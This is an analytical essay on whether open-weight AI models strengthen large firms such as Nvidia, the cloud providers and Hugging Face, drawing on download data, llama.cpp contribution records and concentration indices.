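Nvidia has an even stronger position. It takes 80–90% of AI chip revenue, compared with about 7% for AMD and 1.5% for Intel, according to figures that Lee and colleagues cite. Nvidia is the strongest example for the argument because it holds a scarce asset and loses little when models become free.

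But closed models also need chips, so openness strengthens Nvidia only if it leads people to run more AI in total, or to run it on Nvidia's chips instead of those Google and Amazon design for their own clouds. Both effects are likely, but nobody has measured them.

### Cloud computing

The AI Now Institute, a research group that studies corporate power in AI, argues that Amazon, Microsoft and Google have advantages over smaller cloud companies such as Oracle and CoreWeave, including better access to data, customers and skilled staff. A customer that already keeps its records with Microsoft, for example, can add an open-weight model from the same supplier without signing a new contract.

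New companies that host open models are the clearest evidence against this argument. If all good models were closed, a host such as Fireworks AI would have little to sell unless the models' owners agreed to supply it. With open weights, these companies don't have to pay to train a model, but the need to buy or rent chips remains a barrier.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also became important developers without owning a large cloud business. According to Taboga, Moonshot was reportedly preparing in July 2026 to list its shares in Hong Kong at a valuation of about $30 billion, with annual recurring revenue of $300 million. At a hundred times revenue, investors were paying for growth they hoped to see, but they evidently did not think a company needed its own cloud to profit from a model.

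Moonshot needed other companies' computers to meet demand for K3. It has sought up to 30% of the revenue that Microsoft, Amazon and Google earn from the model. Even if they agreed to 30%, they would keep 70% to cover their costs and profit. This supports the claim that much of the income from a released model goes to those who own the computers. Moonshot's request also shows that a developer with a good model and a restrictive licence can demand a share.

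### Distribution

Most customers want a finished service, and the weights are only one part of it. Taboga lists other parts, including a way to search for current information, enough servers, and a supplier that is legally responsible if something goes wrong. Azoulay and his co-authors add that companies can put their own models in front of users by default, for instance in Google's Chrome browser or Meta's WhatsApp.

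Share prices after K3's launch loosely fit this account, since companies that mainly sell models fell far more than those with many other businesses.

Meta is harder to reconcile with the argument. It has one of the largest audiences in the world, yet many developers who once used Llama have moved to Qwen. Fortune (2026), citing Hugging Face, reports that Meta's models had 227 million downloads that year by mid-August and Google's had 418 million. Alibaba claimed more than 3 billion downloads for Qwen in six months. Alibaba may have counted differently, so the comparison is unreliable, but other evidence also puts Qwen well ahead.

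Meta's audience helps it put a chatbot in front of WhatsApp users, but doesn't make Llama a better choice for a programmer in Jakarta who wants to summarise legal documents. A complementary asset is valuable only for products that depend on it, so a company with enormous assets can still lose developers to a competitor with better models.

Outside improvements also helped Meta less than the argument predicts, because its competitors could use them as well. For example, tools that developers first wrote for Llama now run Qwen too.

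### Data

Large companies hold a lot of data that nobody else can train on, and someone who downloads a model doesn't get that data. Taboga lists Google's index of the web and YouTube, the posts on X, and the corrections that customers make when they use ChatGPT or Claude.

A company that releases its model can also lose some of the data it would get from users. When a hospital runs Qwen on its own machines, Alibaba never sees the doctors' questions or learns which answers they rejected. If the hospital used Alibaba's API instead, Alibaba could learn from that use if the contract allowed it. User feedback therefore tends to strengthen the companies that run the service.

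Private data matters less where good public data exists. Azoulay and his co-authors give the example of protein structures, which researchers have collected in a public database since the 1970s. Soon after Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, a university team built a similar model called RoseTTAFold.

Competitors may also get around the problem through distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 3.4 million of those exchanges to Moonshot.

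Taboga doubts that copying answers is enough for long tasks. Suppose an imitator has a 1% chance at each step of departing from what the original model would have done. Over 100 steps, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The imitator then faces a situation its training examples do not cover, and it may fail to recover. This calculation assumes that departures are independent. A developer can also reduce the problem by letting the imitator practise on its own. Distillation therefore weakens the advantage of private data, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

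### Compared with closed models

To conclude that openness strengthens large companies, one must compare what happened with what would have happened if the same models had been closed. Google, Microsoft and Amazon would still have had their data centres. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would have faced fewer cheap alternatives, and Fireworks would have had less to offer.

Releasing a model mostly shifts income from companies that sell models to companies that sell what people need to run them. Nvidia gains from this, while a developer like Zhipu, whose main product is a model, can lose heavily when a competitor releases a better one. Free models threaten the prices Google can charge for Gemini but bring customers to its cloud. The shift makes AI more concentrated overall only if the sellers of computing are fewer or more powerful than the sellers of models. That is true of chip sellers but doubtful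 for hosting companies, since customers can often choose among many of them.

### Running a model at home

A person who runs a model on a laptop doesn't need the cloud. Lee and colleagues tested how much independence this brings by studying llama.cpp, the program that popular apps such as Ollama and LM Studio use to run models locally. For each of the 7,681 changes the project accepted between March 2023 and March 2026, they recorded who wrote it and which part of the program it affected.

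In the early months of llama.cpp, individuals wrote about 65% of the changes. By 2026 their share had dropped to about 30%, as companies and the project's core team did more of the work. By then the software supported 104 families of models and 17 kinds of hardware system.

Some corporate contributions served the contributor's own interests. Llama.cpp can use Vulkan, a standard that lets the same program run on graphics chips from different makers. Nvidia contributed little to the project's Vulkan code until late 2024, but wrote about half of the changes to it by 2026. One of Nvidia's changes added a feature that works only on its own hardware, and another contributor immediately asked whether a version for all makers' chips could follow.

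Among the 69 model families with at least five changes, the company that released the models typically contributed nothing to the code for running them. The core team and people with no known employer did most of this work. Someone who wants to run a new model at home may therefore have to wait until these contributors add support for it.

In February 2026 llama.cpp's core team joined Hugging Face, whose investors include Google, Amazon, Nvidia, Intel and AMD. The software kept its permissive MIT licence, but many users now find a model on Hugging Face, convert it with a script that the company's staff contributed, and run it in a program that its staff maintain. Lee and colleagues conclude that running models locally lets more people use AI but leaves chipmakers and Hugging Face in control of much of what makes local use practical.

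Their evidence shows dependence more clearly than control. A company can have many changes accepted into a project without being able to direct it. If Hugging Face began to favour certain models, other developers could legally copy llama.cpp and develop it separately, though they would need to find maintainers. Hugging Face is also much smaller than its best-known investors, and it reportedly turned down $500 million from Nvidia to avoid having a single dominant investor.

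Nvidia is less dominant on home computers than in data centres. Versions for its hardware made up about half of the llama.cpp downloads built for a particular company's hardware (24.3% of all labelled downloads, out of 49.8% for the six makers listed). Versions for Apple, Huawei, AMD, Intel and Qualcomm hardware made up the rest. People who run models locally still depend on large hardware companies, but they have more of them to choose from.

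### Measuring concentration

Openness could also create new dominant companies among those that release models. Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. It ranges from close to 0 for a market with thousands of tiny firms to 1 for a monopoly. If three firms have 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the index is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. With three equal firms it is 0.33, and with shares of 90%, 5% and 5% it is about 0.82. Under their 2023 guidelines, American competition authorities treat a market above 0.18 as highly concentrated.

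Longpre and colleagues applied this index to Hugging Face's internal records, which cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 total downloads. For most results, they counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation, to exclude automated downloads of old models. In some calculations, they credited a derivative's downloads to the developer of the original model, so a compressed copy of Llama counted towards Meta's share.

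Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40–60% of downloads. Their share then fell steeply, and developers outside the top 20 went from 20% to more than half. Downloads of the most popular models show a similar shift away from companies:

| Type of developer | Up to 2022 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 69.2% | 44.9% | 37.0% |
| Individual users | 16.5% | 34.0% | 38.7% |
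| Online communities | 0.0% | 7.9% | 9.6% |
| Universities | 9.6% | 9.1% | 9.2% |
| Non-profits | 4.7% | 4.1% | 5.4% |

Most of the change had happened by 2023, and much of it came from image generators. After the release of Stable Diffusion, an open model that makes pictures from text, thousands of people published small adaptations of it for particular artistic styles. Models of this type rose from less than 1% of downloads to about 20%. This is good evidence that released weights let many more people help develop image models, but weak evidence that large companies lost influence over language models.

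Longpre and colleagues report a 2021 index of about 0.3 for countries and 0.6 for developers, but they probably reversed the two numbers. The United States had more than 60% of downloads, which adds at least 0.6² = 0.36 to the index for countries, so that index cannot have been 0.3. An index of 0.6 for developers would require one developer to have at least 60% of downloads, but the three largest together had only 40–60%.

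### New intermediaries and new leaders

Many people now download models from groups that mainly compress and convert other people's models, rather than from the original developer or a company. In the year to August 2025, three such groups had 24.4% of downloads of models created in that year. The largest, LM Studio's community account, had 16.4%. By August 2026, another such account, Unsloth, was the third-largest source of derivatives on Hugging Face, according to Constellation Research.

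Such intermediaries can influence which models people use, because a model that nobody has converted is much harder to run at home. Their influence is weak, though, since someone else can convert the same weights in a few hours and LM Studio can't stop them.

Longpre and colleagues also found that concentration began to rise again in 2025. DeepSeek and Qwen together accounted for 14% of downloads of models created in the year to August, and China's share (17.1%) passed that of the United States (15.8%). Concentration was still low by the usual index, the sum of the squares of developers' shares. The ten largest developers contributed 0.046 to the index that year, and the others could add at most 0.010 because none had more than 2.2% of downloads. Even if every download from the three intermediaries belonged to Qwen, the index would be only about 0.1.

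The result depends heavily on what counts as the market. People who download open models of all kinds have many suppliers. Those who adapt language models rely mostly on Qwen, whose 69% share of new language-model derivatives in February 2026 contributes 0.48 to the index. Nearly everyone who needs data-centre chips buys from Nvidia, whose share of AI chip revenue contributes between 0.64 and 0.81.

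### Why 1.5% of models get nearly all the downloads

The analyst firm theCUBE Research reports that 1.5% of the models on Hugging Face accounted for 99.2% of downloads in 2026. The site had 2.96 million public models in August, so 1.5% is about 44,000 models. If they shared the downloads equally, each would have about 0.002%, and the index would be practically zero. The figure mainly shows that most uploads are experiments, duplicates or student projects that hardly anyone else wants. About 85.6% of the models had been downloaded fewer than 200 times.

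Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that the 200 most popular models had 49.6% of downloads. This is probably a mistake, because Longpre and colleagues had found exactly the same percentage for a group of 2,875 models, made up of the top 200 from each week over five years. If only 200 models had that share, downloads would be much more concentrated.

Different counting methods also make these reports hard to compare. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads by August 2025, whereas the 2026 figures imply only about 426,000. Lifetime downloads don't go down, so the two counts must have used different rules.

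### When popularity becomes market power

A company has market power if it can profitably raise its prices or worsen its terms. Downloads do not measure this. In a later version of their paper, Longpre and colleagues replaced "market power" with "usage share" and explained that downloads do not measure revenue or economic power.

Popularity brings little market power when users can easily leave. Alibaba can't start charging for a Qwen model that it has already released under a permissive licence. Hugging Face reports that developers' engagement with a new open model peaks almost immediately and lasts about six weeks on average. Llama's popularity did not stop its users from moving to Qwen.

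Switching models costs more for a firm that has already built a product on one. For example, a firm might pay a host $5,000 a month to run a fine-tuned model, and moving to a different model might cost it $15,000 in new training and tests. If the host raises its price, the firm can move the same weights to another host for very little, so the host has almost no power over it.

The model's owner has more power if its licence lets it charge every host. It could then raise the cost everywhere at once, and the firm could avoid the increase only by changing models. If the firm plans a year ahead, it will accept an increase of up to $15,000 ÷ 12 = $1,250 a month, or 25%, before changing models becomes worthwhile. Moonshot's licence for K3 gives it some of this power over larger hosts, although smaller ones can still offer the model without an agreement.

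The owner of a popular open model can also use that popularity to sell the next version. Developers who know Qwen well and have built tools around it may prefer paying for a closed successor to starting again with another model family. Alibaba may have some of this advantage with the closed Qwen4-Max, though competition from Kimi K3.1 Pro and other good open models limits it.

Control over distribution could become a problem in the same way. Azoulay said in MIT Sloan's *Openness, control, and competition in the generative AI marketplace* that companies controlling the main models could decide which applications to allow and what share of revenue to take, as Apple and Google do with phone apps. Hugging Face could try something similar if developers had no other practical way to find and run models. At present, developers can publish the same files elsewhere, and users don't need Hugging Face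 to run models they have already downloaded.
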